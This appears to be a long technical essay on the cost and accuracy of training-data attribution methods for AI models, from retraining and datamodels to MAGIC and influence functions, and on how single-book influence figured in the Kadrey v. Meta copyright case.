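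Dai and Gifford conclude that tracing an output to one image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's commercial diffusion models. They extrapolate this from 162,770 images to about a billion. They make an exception for near-copies of training images, which commercial models produce at a rate of about one in a million. Even in the test most favourable to their conclusion, where images had only black and white pixels, just 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed exactly the same under every removal. The finding concerns single removals, so it doesn't rule out tracing an output to a large group of images.

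SISA could already remove items exactly by retraining part of the model each time, despite Gifford's statement, quoted in *When AI art has no author* (Gordon, 2026), that "all previous methods were approximate". The new advance is removing single items exactly from a generative model without any retraining, which works only if the model's developer planned for it. Sharding has the same restriction, and *To forget is to preserve* (2026) calls it impractical to add to an existing model.

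An ensemble's scores could still be useful for an ordinary model if removing training data affected both in the same way. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports a partial test with 384 training images. It compared a 16-member ensemble with 385 conventionally trained models, one for the full set and one for each removal. For each of 1,024 generated images, the test checked whether any of the eight most influential training images was also among the eight that looked most similar. This happened 272 times with the ensemble and 283 times with retraining, against about 159 expected by chance. The test did not compare the two methods' rankings with each other, so they could have picked different images even though they matched visual similarity about equally often.

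## Estimates that need fewer retrainings or none

Removing items one at a time is slow because each training run gives information about only one item. A run that leaves out many items at once can contribute to the scores of all of them.

### Training on random subsets

Suppose someone trains m models, each on a random half of the data. Any given item will be in the training data of about half the models. Subtracting those models' average query loss from the average for the other models gives an estimate of the item's influence. The same m models work for every item and query, so the number of runs no longer has to grow with n.

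Each average covers m/2 models. If σ is the standard deviation of the loss between models, each average has a variance of 2σ²/m. The difference between the two averages then has a variance of 4σ²/m and a standard error of

2σ/√m

This σ is somewhat larger than the one for repeated runs on the same data, because the models differ in both data and seed.

Detecting an effect of size δ at z standard errors takes 4z²σ²/δ² models. With the values from the earlier example (σ = 0.01, δ = 0.0001 and z = 2), that is 160,000 models. These cover all the items together, whereas leave-one-out needed 80,000 repeats for each item. If training on half the data takes half the time, the 160,000 models would take about 73 GPU-hours for the CIFAR-10 classifier that trains in 3.3 seconds, and would cost $110 to $220. Leave-one-out would cost at least $5 million.

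For Llama 3.1 405B, 160,000 runs on half the data would still cost $5 trillion to $10 trillion. Training on subsets removes the factor n from the total cost, but each run is still expensive and the noise remains.

The estimate also measures an item's effect in a smaller training set. If that effect shrinks as 1/n, it is about twice as large in half the data. Scores for duplicates change more. Two copies of the same document both have leave-one-out scores near zero, but when models are trained on random halves of the data, a model that lacks one copy also lacks the other about half the time, so each copy gets roughly half the credit for their shared content. This result differs from leave-one-out influence, though someone deciding whom to pay might prefer it.

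Training on larger subsets comes closer to leave-one-out but gives noisier estimates. If each of m models trains on a fraction p of the data, the standard error is σ/√(p(1 − p)m). Training on 99 per cent of the data therefore takes about 25 times as many models as training on half for the same precision. If each run omits only one item, the number of runs needed again grows in proportion to n.

### From image classifiers to language models

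Feldman and Zhang used this kind of estimate on image classifiers in 2020. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied it to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each model had about 112 million parameters and trained for 60 epochs. About 100 models trained on any given document and 300 did not, which gives a standard error of 0.12σ.

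Their main measure was a document's influence on itself, which is how much better a model predicts the document's tokens after training on it. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted its tokens with accuracy 65 percentage points higher than models that were not. Formulaic stock-market reports with many near-duplicates scored about 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because even models trained on them had not learned them.

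If the documents had C4's average of 430 tokens, the 400 models for one collection took about 4,000 GPU-hours, or $6,000 to $12,000 at the prices used earlier. Retraining on the full collection once for each document, with that document left out, would have cost $130 million to $260 million. But 400 models are only enough to measure large effects, such as the effect a document often has on its own text. Its effect on an unrelated text is usually far below 0.12σ.

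In 2022 Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels, which are regressions that predict a model's output from the list of items it trained on. The fitting pushes most coefficients to zero, on the assumption that only a few items matter to any one query. Zhang and colleagues report that this work used 300,000 CIFAR-10 models, while *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) reports three million. The smaller number may count only one subset size. With the 3.3-second recipe, three million runs on half the data would now cost only $2,000 to $4,000.

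### How many retrainings a checker needs

Data owners paid based on influence scores may want to check the scores, but most could not afford to compute them. An owner could instead train models on random subsets of the data and measure how well the published scores predict the models' outputs. Estimating the average squared error of these predictions to within ε takes a number of retrainings proportional to 1/ε², regardless of how many items the dataset has.

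Karchmer and colleagues point out that this check is easy to cheat. If a company halved every score to save money, the owner might measure a prediction error of 0.22 without knowing that the unaltered scores would have had an error of 0.022. The checker therefore has to estimate how much worse the published scores are than the best possible ones, without computing the best ones. They show that a checker working alone can do this with on the order of 1/ε³ retrainings. If the checker first sends the company a request and spot-checks part of the reply, on the order of 1/ε² is enough. Ignoring constant factors, ε = 0.01 means 10,000 retrainings instead of a million.

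This guarantee is weak for any one owner. With random halves, the gap between the published scores and the best ones is, up to a constant, the sum of the squared errors in the individual scores. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows an error of about 0.1 in one score. Ruling out an error of 0.001 in any score would take a tolerance of one in a million and about a trillion retrainings. The number of retrainings no longer depends on the number of items, but each is still a full training run, and no outside owner could pay for even one on a frontier model.

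Researchers test their own methods in a similar way. They train models on a few hundred random subsets of the data and predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the items it trained on. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for random guessing.

### Differentiating through a whole training run

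Retraining becomes unnecessary if one can calculate how the finished model would respond to a small change in an item's weight. Give each item i a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss during training, so that 1 means the item counts normally and 0 means it is absent. Then

LOO(i, q) ≈ −∂L(q)/∂wᵢ

where L(q) is the query loss of the finished model and the derivative is taken at wᵢ = 1. The formula extends a straight line from the effect of a slight reduction to the effect of complete removal.

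Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate this derivative exactly, by working backwards through the run:

1. Train the model once, with every random choice fixed, and save some of the intermediate states.
2. Calculate how the query loss changes with each parameter of the finished model.
3. Go back one training step. For each item in that step's batch, calculate how a slightly different weight would have changed the state after the step, and through it the query loss. Add the result to the item's score.
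4. Calculate how the query loss changes with the state before that step, and repeat until the start of the run.

Differentiating backward through training is the same procedure as the backward pass through a network's layers, with training steps in place of layers. One pass gives the derivatives for all n items because they are all derivatives of the same number, the query loss.

Step 3 requires the model's state at every training step, and saving every state would take far too much storage. REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), saves a few states and recalculates the others as needed. It can handle models with billions of parameters and runs of thousands of steps. Quirke and colleagues added a version that uses less computation and more disk space. For a run of 10,000 steps, one could save every hundredth state, then rerun each stretch of 100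 steps just before going backwards through it. That takes one extra training run and storage for about 200 states.

In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once. This replaces the whole product n × R × C with 3C to 5C, but only for one query, and each further query takes as much again. On CIFAR-10, one query took about 15 minutes on one A100. For Llama 3.1 405B, each query would cost $190 million to $640 million.

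The estimates are almost perfect for short training runs. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 per cent subsets of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA. The best earlier method scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10. MAGIC's estimates were less accurate when they removed more data, because the linear approximation gets worse further from the original dataset.

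The retrained models in these tests had the same seed and data order as the original, so the scores are trajectory-specific. Estimating expected influence requires repeating the calculation with other seeds and averaging the results, which reintroduces the factor R. Training must also be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an item's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training recipes are not smooth and need adjusting. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the scores leave out any influence items had during those steps.

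### Where the derivative breaks down

MAGIC works much less well on longer runs from random weights. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained a language model with 86 million parameters on a mixture of web text and arithmetic problems. As they worked backwards through the 30,518 training steps, the derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Over the whole run, this compounds to a factor of more than 10^50, while the largest finite number the usual 32-bit format can represent is about 3 × 10^38. Almost 45 per cent of the scores were not finite numbers.

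Capping the derivative at each step gave finite scores, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. With 12 retrained models per seed, neither result was distinguishable from chance. The likely cause is that training amplifies small differences, which is also why a rounding error can make two runs diverge. If a tiny change in an example's weight can produce a very different model, a linear extrapolation cannot predict the effect of removing that example, even when the derivative is exact.

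The method worked over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took a larger model, with 152 million parameters, at four points in its training and calculated the influence of only the data used in the next 100 steps. The LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. These scores apply to an item's effect on the model at the end of the 100 steps, which may be very different from its effect on the finished model.

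Lee and colleagues also compared the scores of the same blocks of text across different seeds, batch sizes and optimisers. The rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09, so even a nearly exact score for one run gave almost no information about the block's score in another. Results for whole categories of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples were always over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the researchers left these examples out of a later stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random.

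### Sharing one pass among many queries

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce the computation per query. A backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several query losses returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. Chen and colleagues compute a limited number of these sums and use them to approximate each query's scores. An extra forward calculation after each pass shows how much of a query's scores that pass captured.

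They tested the method with 500 queries, removing 1 per cent of the training data.

| Backward passes | LDS, CIFAR-10 classifier | LDS, fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (one per query, as in MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Doing a tenth of the work therefore loses more than 60 per cent of the accuracy. Chen and colleagues approximate the LDS for a query as the fraction of its score vector's length that the measurements capture. If the 500 queries had nothing in common, 50 measurements could capture at most √(50/500), or 0.32, on average. The results of 0.34 and 0.39 are only slightly higher, which suggests that different queries depend on largely different training data. Choosing the measurements better may help a little, but it can't increase the overlap between queries.

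### Influence functions

Influence functions use only the finished model. For a model at a minimum of its training loss, the estimate is

LOO(i, q) ≈ (1/n) × g_qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the item's loss, which lists how fast that loss changes with each parameter, and g_q is the gradient of the query loss. H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training loss. At the minimum, the gradients of all the training items sum to zero. Removing one item shifts the parameters, further in directions where the loss is flat than where it curves steeply, and H⁻¹ accounts for that difference. Multiplying by g_q converts the shift into a change in the query loss.

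With a single parameter, the matrix is one number, the curvature. If n is 1,000, the curvature is 2, the item's gradient is 3 and the query's gradient is 4, removing the item moves the parameter by 3/(2 × 1,000) = 0.0015. The query loss then rises by 4 × 0.0015 = 0.006.

A real network's Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, or 1.6 × 10^23 entries for Llama 3.1 405B. This is too large to store or invert, so practical methods approximate it. EK-FAC, one of the most accurate, approximates each layer's curvature separately, using two much smaller matrices. Methods also add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature because the Hessian may have no inverse when training stops short of a minimum. *Under the Influence* notes that such fixes shift the estimate away from leave-one-out influence. The formula also ignores the order of training, so a document gets the same score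 whether it appeared at the start or the end.

The other large computation is the item gradients. Calculating one takes a forward and a backward pass over the item, as training on it does, so calculating all n takes about as much compute as one pass through the training data. For a model that reads its data once, this reduces the compute from n × R × C to roughly C.

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, the first use at that scale. Their method recalculates the item gradients for every new batch of queries. *LoRIF* explains that they compressed the query gradients to fit more of them in memory, so that more queries could share each pass. They found that surface features of the text seemed to drive many of the scores, with more abstract similarities appearing in larger models.

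### Storing the gradients

Anyone who expects many queries can calculate the item gradients once and store them. A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so it needs compressing. The obvious way is to multiply it by a random matrix, but the matrix needed to reduce a gradient from 8 billion numbers to about 4,000 would itself take up 128 terabytes.

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* with a method called LoGRA. A layer's gradient is a sum of products, one per token, of the layer's input and a signal from the backward pass. LoGRA compresses the input and the signal separately before multiplying them, which reduces the matrices to about one gigabyte. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a dataset of a billion tokens, it processed data up to 6,500 times faster than EK-FAC.

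*LoRIF* compresses the stored gradients further by keeping each one as the product of two thin matrices. The table gives the paper's measurements on one H200 chip for the smaller models and two for Apertus-70B, and shows the most accurate version of *LoRIF*. Each batch had 487 queries for GPT2-small and 1,000 for the other models.

| Model and training items | Method | Preparation | Stored gradients | Time per batch |
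|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, 233,000 sequences | EK-FAC | 7 hours | None | 20 hours |
| | LoGRA | 37 minutes | 575 GiB | 3.5 minutes |
| | *LoRIF* | 6 hours | 511 GiB | 4.8 minutes |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million examples | LoGRA | 68 hours | 1,639 GiB | 13 minutes |
| | *LoRIF* | 72 hours | 647 GiB | 8 minutes |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million examples | LoGRA | 180 hours | 1,815 GiB | 18 minutes |
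| | *LoRIF* | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 14 minutes |

A version of *LoRIF* that needs less computation took 68 hours for OLMo-3-7B and 186 for Apertus-70B. Almost all the preparation time for the two large models was spent calculating gradients, so better compression can hardly shorten it. At the prices used earlier, 200 hours on two chips costs about $600 to $1,200, which is very little for a model with 70 billion parameters. But the 3.8 million examples are the model's fine-tuning data, cut off at 512 tokens each, and its pretraining data is thousands of times larger.

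The stored gradients can also take up much more space than the training data. The training text for GPT2-small takes up about half a gigabyte, and the gradients take up about a thousand times as much.

### Whether the cost is on a par with pretraining

In *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, a report on the prospects for using these methods, Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) concluded that preparing influence functions for a frontier model would cost about as much as pretraining it. They considered this "no longer infeasible" for a large company.

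Computing a gradient for every training item takes the same forward and backward passes as training on every item once. *LoRIF* used 400 GPU-hours for at most 1.9 billion tokens. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens on which Apertus-70B trained would take at least 3 million GPU-hours, compared with about 6 million for the main training run. A developer could avoid this extra computation by saving compressed gradients during training, but those gradients would come from the unfinished model at each step, and the formula requires gradients from the finished model.

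Cheng and colleagues estimate that storing 16,384 numbers for each of 60 billion sequences would take about one petabyte (a million gigabytes). This is of the right order but probably low, because it assumes one byte per number and four bytes is common. At the sizes in the table, *LoRIF* would need 5.7 petabytes for 15 billion documents. Comparing 1,000 queries with all of them would take about 39 days on the hardware in the test, or about an hour on a thousand such machines. Cheng and colleagues expect approximate search methods to make the comparison much faster.

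The next table compares the methods for Llama 3.1 405B, with documents as the items.

| Method | Compute | Price | Each further query |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retraining per document | 15.6 billion runs | $1–2 million trillion | Test all the models |
| 400 models on random halves | 200 full runs | $13–26 billion | Test 400 models |
| MAGIC | 3–5 runs | $190–640 million | The same cost again |
| Influence functions | About 1 run | $64–128 million | Search the stored gradients |

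Only influence functions take about as much compute as pretraining and can then answer further queries with little additional compute. They are also the least accurate of the methods that researchers have compared directly. Quirke and colleagues tested four methods on a fine-tuned GPT-2, using the same 400 retrained models for each. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates MAGIC by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the curvature as constant within each, scored 0.39. EK-FAC scored 0.26, and TrackStar, which compresses and stores gradients much as LoGRA does, scored 0.18.

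Calculating these scores would take as much compute as another pretraining run, and on small models they correlate weakly with the effects of retraining. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the accuracy on large models was unknown and that nobody had a good way to measure it. *LoRIF* has since shown that the calculation works for a model with 70 billion parameters, but only on fine-tuning data, and it leaves the accuracy at pretraining scale to future work.

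### Checking estimates when the true scores are unavailable

The direct way to test an estimate is to retrain without individual items, as *LoRIF* did in 2,500 of its 2,550 runs on a very small dataset. An LDS test needs only a few hundred retrainings. Chen and colleagues show that if the effects of items add up, the correlation between predicted and actual results over random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true scores of all n items. A few hundred retrainings can therefore be enough to measure the overall accuracy of a billion scores, but they can't show whether any particular score is right.

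In *LoRIF*'s experiments the two tests roughly agreed, with a correlation of 0.34 on random halves of the data and 0.40 on single removals. But LDS figures from different papers are hard to compare. EK-FAC scored 0.26 in Quirke and colleagues' test, which removed a small part of the data, and 0.39 in *LoRIF*'s, which removed half and averaged five models per subset to reduce noise. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) adds that agreement with noisy retraining results does not guarantee that a method is better at finding relevant documents.

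For models too large to retrain even a few hundred times, researchers use substitutes such as the tail-patch test, which trains the finished model for one more step on the highest-scoring items and measures how much more probable the query's answer becomes. On OLMo-3-7B, the increase was 0.99 per cent for *LoRIF* and 0.55 per cent for LoGRA. On GPT2-small, methods with a higher LDS generally did better on this test, which is some reason to trust it.

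But the tail-patch test favours gradient methods almost by design, because they select items whose gradients resemble the query's, and a training step on such items is bound to help. The test also measures the effect of training on a document again. This effect can be tiny for a document the model has memorised, even if that document was the model's only source for its content.

*LoRIF* also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate from 1 to 5 how relevant the top-scoring item was to each query. On Apertus-70B, *LoRIF* averaged 2.9 and LoGRA 2.2. Relevant results are useful to a reader, but a relevant document may have had no influence if hundreds of others contained the same information.

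### What a controlled check found

*Under the Influence* reports a stricter check that still needs few retrainings, using GPT-2 models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers removed every training sentence they could find with a chosen property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test questions that the first model, trained on all the data, got right and the second got wrong. The removed sentences as a group must have mattered for those questions, so a good influence method should rank them highly.

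The share of the ten highest-ranked training sentences that had the pattern varied widely. It was up to 86 per cent for sentences like "There are few cars", at most 51 per cent for two other patterns, and it was 30 per cent for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A plain keyword search found the reflexive sentences every time. K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent of the three influence methods. The rankings used the difference between an item's scores for the right answer and for a wrong one, an advantage that is missing in practice. For two of the four patterns, scores for the right answer alone were not enough.

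Facts were harder to trace. For a model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. With K-FAC, about two thirds mentioned just one. Deleting the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on the facts only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The models may learn many facts from scattered mentions, in which case the scores understate how well the estimates work.

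The experiment establishes the importance of only the deleted sentences. A high score for any other sentence could be an error or could reveal an influence nobody expected, and finding out which requires another retraining. *Under the Influence* describes a parallel study by William Dai and colleagues that did this retraining for 15 grammatical patterns. Removing the highest-scoring sentences that did not contain the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so at least some of the unexpected high scores were correct.

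## Why large AI companies do not compute it either

The companies with the most compute could not pay for the full calculation even if they spent their entire compute budgets on it. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Retraining Llama 3.1 405B once costs $64 million to $128 million, so OpenAI's 2026 budget would pay for between 390 and 780 retrainings. The full calculation requires one retraining for each of 15.6 billion documents, which would take 20 to 40 million years at that rate of spending.

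### What a year's budget would buy

Anthropic spends on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023.

Much of this money goes to running finished models for users. Anthropic's expenses were about $9.7 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of that to compute for research and development and $2.7 billion to compute for serving users. These figures are based on press reports of the company's projections from late in the year.

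Final training runs take only a small part of the research budget. OpenAI's share in 2024 was about a tenth. Denain and Wu found shares of 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public. Z.ai's research compute budget for a year, $216 million, would pay for between one and three retrainings of Llama 3.1 405B.

| Compute budget | Amount | Retrainings of Llama 3.1 405B |
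|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, commitment for 2026 | $50 billion | 390–780 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate | $40 billion | 310–630 |
| Anthropic, research and development in 2025 | $4.1 billion | 32–64 |
| OpenAI, final training runs in 2024 | $0.5 billion | 4–8 |

Borrowing other companies' chips would not help much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so even if OpenAI used all of it, the calculation would be at most ten times faster.

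These budgets rule out scoring every document in a full-size model, but not scoring one chosen document in that model or every document in a much smaller one. Companies have reasons other than budget for not doing the latter two.

### One chosen document at full scale

Scoring one document takes one extra training run if the company can reproduce the original run exactly, and at least two if it can't. For Llama 3.1 405B, one run would cost $128 million and two would cost $256 million.

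A leading AI company could pay to retrain a large model without one training example, but it would rarely learn much. If the two training runs used different random seeds, the difference between the resulting models would be mostly noise. Matching the runs would reduce this problem, but the result might not hold for the company's next model.

Measuring leave-one-out influence also looks like poor value compared with what else the money could buy. When Meta was looking for books to train Llama on, its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Measuring the influence of just one book on Llama 3.1 405B would also have cost about $100 million.

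A test that needs no retraining can often answer a document owner's question. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over its use of their books. To find out whether Llama had memorised the books, experts on both sides gave it prompts designed to make it repeat its training text. Neither side got more than 50 tokens from any of the books. This test can't rule out other kinds of influence, since a book may improve a model's grammar or its handling of plot even if the model can't reproduce a page of it.

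### Every document in a small model

Retraining GPT-2 small a million times, leaving out a different document each time, costs $1.3 million to $2.5 million, a minor expense for a company with a budget in the billions. But Llama's training data contains 15,600 times as many documents.

Shrinking only the model would still leave the computation too expensive. Training GPT-2 small on all 15.6 trillion tokens would take about 13,000 GPU-hours, or $20,000 to $39,000, so the 15.6 billion runs that leave-one-out requires would cost $300 trillion to $600 trillion. A stand-in therefore needs both a small model and a small dataset. But a document in a small dataset has fewer near-duplicates, and for that reason alone its score may be high in the stand-in and close to zero in the full-size model.

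Researchers have also tested whether model size matters, mostly with whole datasets. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025) trained small and large language models on different choices of training data and compared their predictions. The predictions generally correlated highly, so a data change that helped the small model on a given text usually helped the large one too. However, small models did not respond to every change in the same way as large ones.

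In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI measured how often small models correctly predict which of two datasets will produce the better large model. They prepared 25 training datasets that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. On each dataset they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, for 1,050 models in all. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset for the largest size about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

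An accuracy of 80 per cent is useful to a developer choosing between datasets, but much less encouraging for leave-one-out influence. Small models picked the wrong dataset in a fifth of the comparisons, even though the 25 datasets differed in billions of tokens. Two datasets that differ in one document are far more alike than any pair in the study, so predicting the better one would be close to guessing at any model size. The largest models in *DataDecide* were also 400 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

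Other evidence also suggests that scores for single items would transfer badly from small models to larger ones. The scores Lee and colleagues calculated were not reproduced even when the seed changed, so a larger model is unlikely to reproduce them. Grosse and colleagues found that influence rests on more abstract similarities in larger models. This suggests a further, systematic difference, because a small model may be unable to learn what makes some documents valuable to a large one.

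### What developers measure instead

Developers mostly make decisions about large groups of documents, such as whether to include a source, how strictly to filter web pages, or how much code to mix in. They decide by running data ablations, in which they leave out or reweight the whole group, train small models, and compare the results.

Grouping saves more than one might expect, because it reduces two factors of the cost at once. If documents come in groups of k, there are n/k groups to remove. If the effects within a group add up, the group's effect is also k times as large as a single document's, and since the number of repeats falls with the square of the effect, each group needs k² times fewer. The total becomes

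(n/k) × (R/k²) × C = nRC/k³

Using groups of 1,000 documents would reduce the computation by a factor of a billion, as long as R does not reach its minimum of one run. If the documents' effects instead have random signs and largely cancel, the group's effect grows only as the square root of the group size k, and the computation falls by a factor of k², or one million.

According to the court's order, Meta downloaded Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated books, in October 2022 to find out whether training on them was worthwhile. If it was, Meta planned to license those books or similar ones. It tested the collection as a whole, which was what it could decide to buy. Its staff came to regard books as some of the best training data available, and after failing to get licences, the company trained on the pirated copies.

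Safety researchers have used the same approach on dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered a training set to remove text that could help someone make biological weapons, and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. By the 6ND rule, one such run takes about 26,000 GPU-hours and costs $38,000 to $77,000. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. It also made that knowledge hard to restore through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, although the models could still use such information when it was in the prompt.

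The experiment gives convincing evidence about the removed text as a group, because the effect was large and the researchers actually trained without that text. It cannot identify which of the removed documents mattered, but a developer who wants the knowledge gone hardly needs to know, since the filter removes them all.

Scores for single documents can even be a poor guide to what to remove. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) gives an example of trying to make a model less toxic. Dropping the highest-scoring tenth of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10 per cent. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33 per cent, but made the model 21 per cent worse on perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and 13 per cent worse on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The scores mixed up passages that really were toxic with common function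 words that toxic and harmless texts share and with odd tokens in otherwise harmless text, and only the toxic passages are a good reason to drop a document.

The paper recommends attributing behaviour to the units that one can change. It also warns that very broad groups can hide opposing effects. If half of a group helps and the other half harms, removing the group may change nothing, and a developer would wrongly conclude that its contents don't matter.

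*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026) sorts documents into 576 bins because the scores for individual documents were too noisy to use. If Llama's documents were spread evenly over that many bins, each bin would hold about 27 million.

At this level, exact retraining is affordable, at least for small models. Leaving out each of 576 bins in turn takes 577 training runs, including the baseline. For the model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, that would cost $120,000 to $230,000, compared with $4 billion to $8 billion for leaving out each document in turn. For Llama 3.1 405B, it would cost $37 billion to $74 billion, about what a leading company now spends on compute in a year, so exact computation at full scale is too expensive even for 576 bins.

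A developer can test a few groups on a large model more cheaply by changing the data only near the end of training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* recommends this as a trial before a larger run. Repeating the last tenth of the Llama run would cost $6 million to $13 million. The test measures a group's effect on a model that is already nearly finished, so text that matters early in training could look useless.

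### The figure of 0.06 per cent in *Kadrey v. Meta*

The influence of single items became a legal argument in the case that thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, brought against Meta. Meta did not deny copying their books but relied on fair use, a defence in American copyright law that depends heavily on whether the copying harms the market for the original work.

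The plaintiffs, a group of authors, argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Meta replied that nobody would pay such fees, because one book is worth next to nothing to a language model. An expert witness for Meta stated that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 per cent, "a meaningless change no different from noise". Vincent quotes the passage from a Vanity Fair report in an April 2025 commentary. In its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), Meta cited a declaration by its expert witness Ungar, called the contribution of any individual book "infinitesimally small and negligible", and said the plaintiffs had offered no direct rebuttal.

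The researcher Lucas Beyer objected, and Vincent agrees, that the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the model's size, how long it was trained, the details of the benchmarks and, above all, the variation between runs. If the figure is in percentage points, it amounts to six answers on a test with 10,000 questions. Retraining on identical data with a new seed could easily change more answers than that.

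Taken at face value, the result is what we would expect whether or not books are valuable. The plaintiffs say it is undisputed that Meta downloaded more than two million works from the fiction section of Library Genesis in 2022. Suppose these works together raised a benchmark score by five points, which would be a large gain. The average work would then account for 0.0000025 points, which is 24,000 times too small to detect in an experiment that can't detect effects below 0.06 points. If results varied between runs by 0.06 points, detecting the average work's effect at two standard errors would take about 4.6 billion runs with the work and as many without it.

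The experiment therefore supports only the claim that no single book makes a visible difference to a benchmark. Benchmarks may also be the wrong test, since a novel is more likely to affect how a model writes fiction than how it answers multiple-choice questions.

### Whether negligible contributions add up

A sound economic argument supports Meta's view. A buyer who can get nearly the same model without a given book has no reason to pay much for it, and leave-one-out influence measures what the buyer would lose. Bargaining also costs money. Meta argued that authors usually hold the relevant rights themselves, so licensing would take hundreds of thousands or even millions of separate negotiations. If Meta had spread the $100 million it once discussed over two million works, each would have earned $50, which is less than a lawyer charges for an hour.

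But the same argument applied to every book would make the whole collection worthless, and nobody in the case believed that. The court wrote in its order that everyone agrees language models work better when they train on more high-quality text. It cited paragraphs 42 to 48 of Ungar's declaration, which include the three paragraphs that Meta cites for the insignificance of a single book. The two claims are compatible because millions of books can have a large effect together even if each one has a very small effect.

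The sum of the individual effects is likely to be lower than the effect of removing the same texts together. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss falls roughly in proportion to D^−0.095, where D is the amount of training text, when text is what limits the model. If a corpus consisted only of 156 million books of equal length, removing one would raise the loss by about 0.00000006 per cent. For half the books, these individual effects would add up to 4.8 per cent, but removing them together would raise the loss by 6.8 per cent. For 99 per cent of the books, the sum would be 9.4 per cent and the joint effect 55 per cent. This calculation treats all text as equally useful, which real text is not. Each book's individual effect is small because all the others are still there to replace it, and duplicate documents have low scores for the same reason.

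*Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) responds mainly that a single book's low marginal value is irrelevant because the market does not deal in single books, and that publishers can collect their authors' consent and sell licences for whole catalogues. Much of its evidence comes from Meta's files. In a strategy document from June 2024, Meta aimed to license 10 to 20 per cent of the text for Llama 4. In another document, it listed active negotiations with 14 holders of collective rights, gave six weeks as the typical time to close a deal, and estimated that OpenAI was spending well over $230 million a year on licensed data.

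Those files also suggest a reason besides cost for not measuring the value of single works. In a message quoted by the plaintiffs, someone at Meta warned that licensing even one book would undermine the fair use strategy. A company that thinks this way might also prefer not to have a table showing what each author's work contributed. This is only a guess about motives, and cost alone would explain why no such table exists.

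Vincent's commentary points out that the figure of 0.06 per cent matters only if every author bargains alone. If all the people who produced the training data acted together, they would account for all of the model's performance. No experiment can decide which group is the right one to measure, because that depends on how well the creators can organise. Vincent suggests measuring the value of data for economic sectors, firms or interest groups, and probably not for individual people or books.

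This seems right, and it applies to Meta as much as to the authors. Leave-one-out influence measures the effect of one withdrawal while everyone else stays. That is the correct measure for an author who negotiates alone, but not for a collective licence, even if someone could compute it perfectly.

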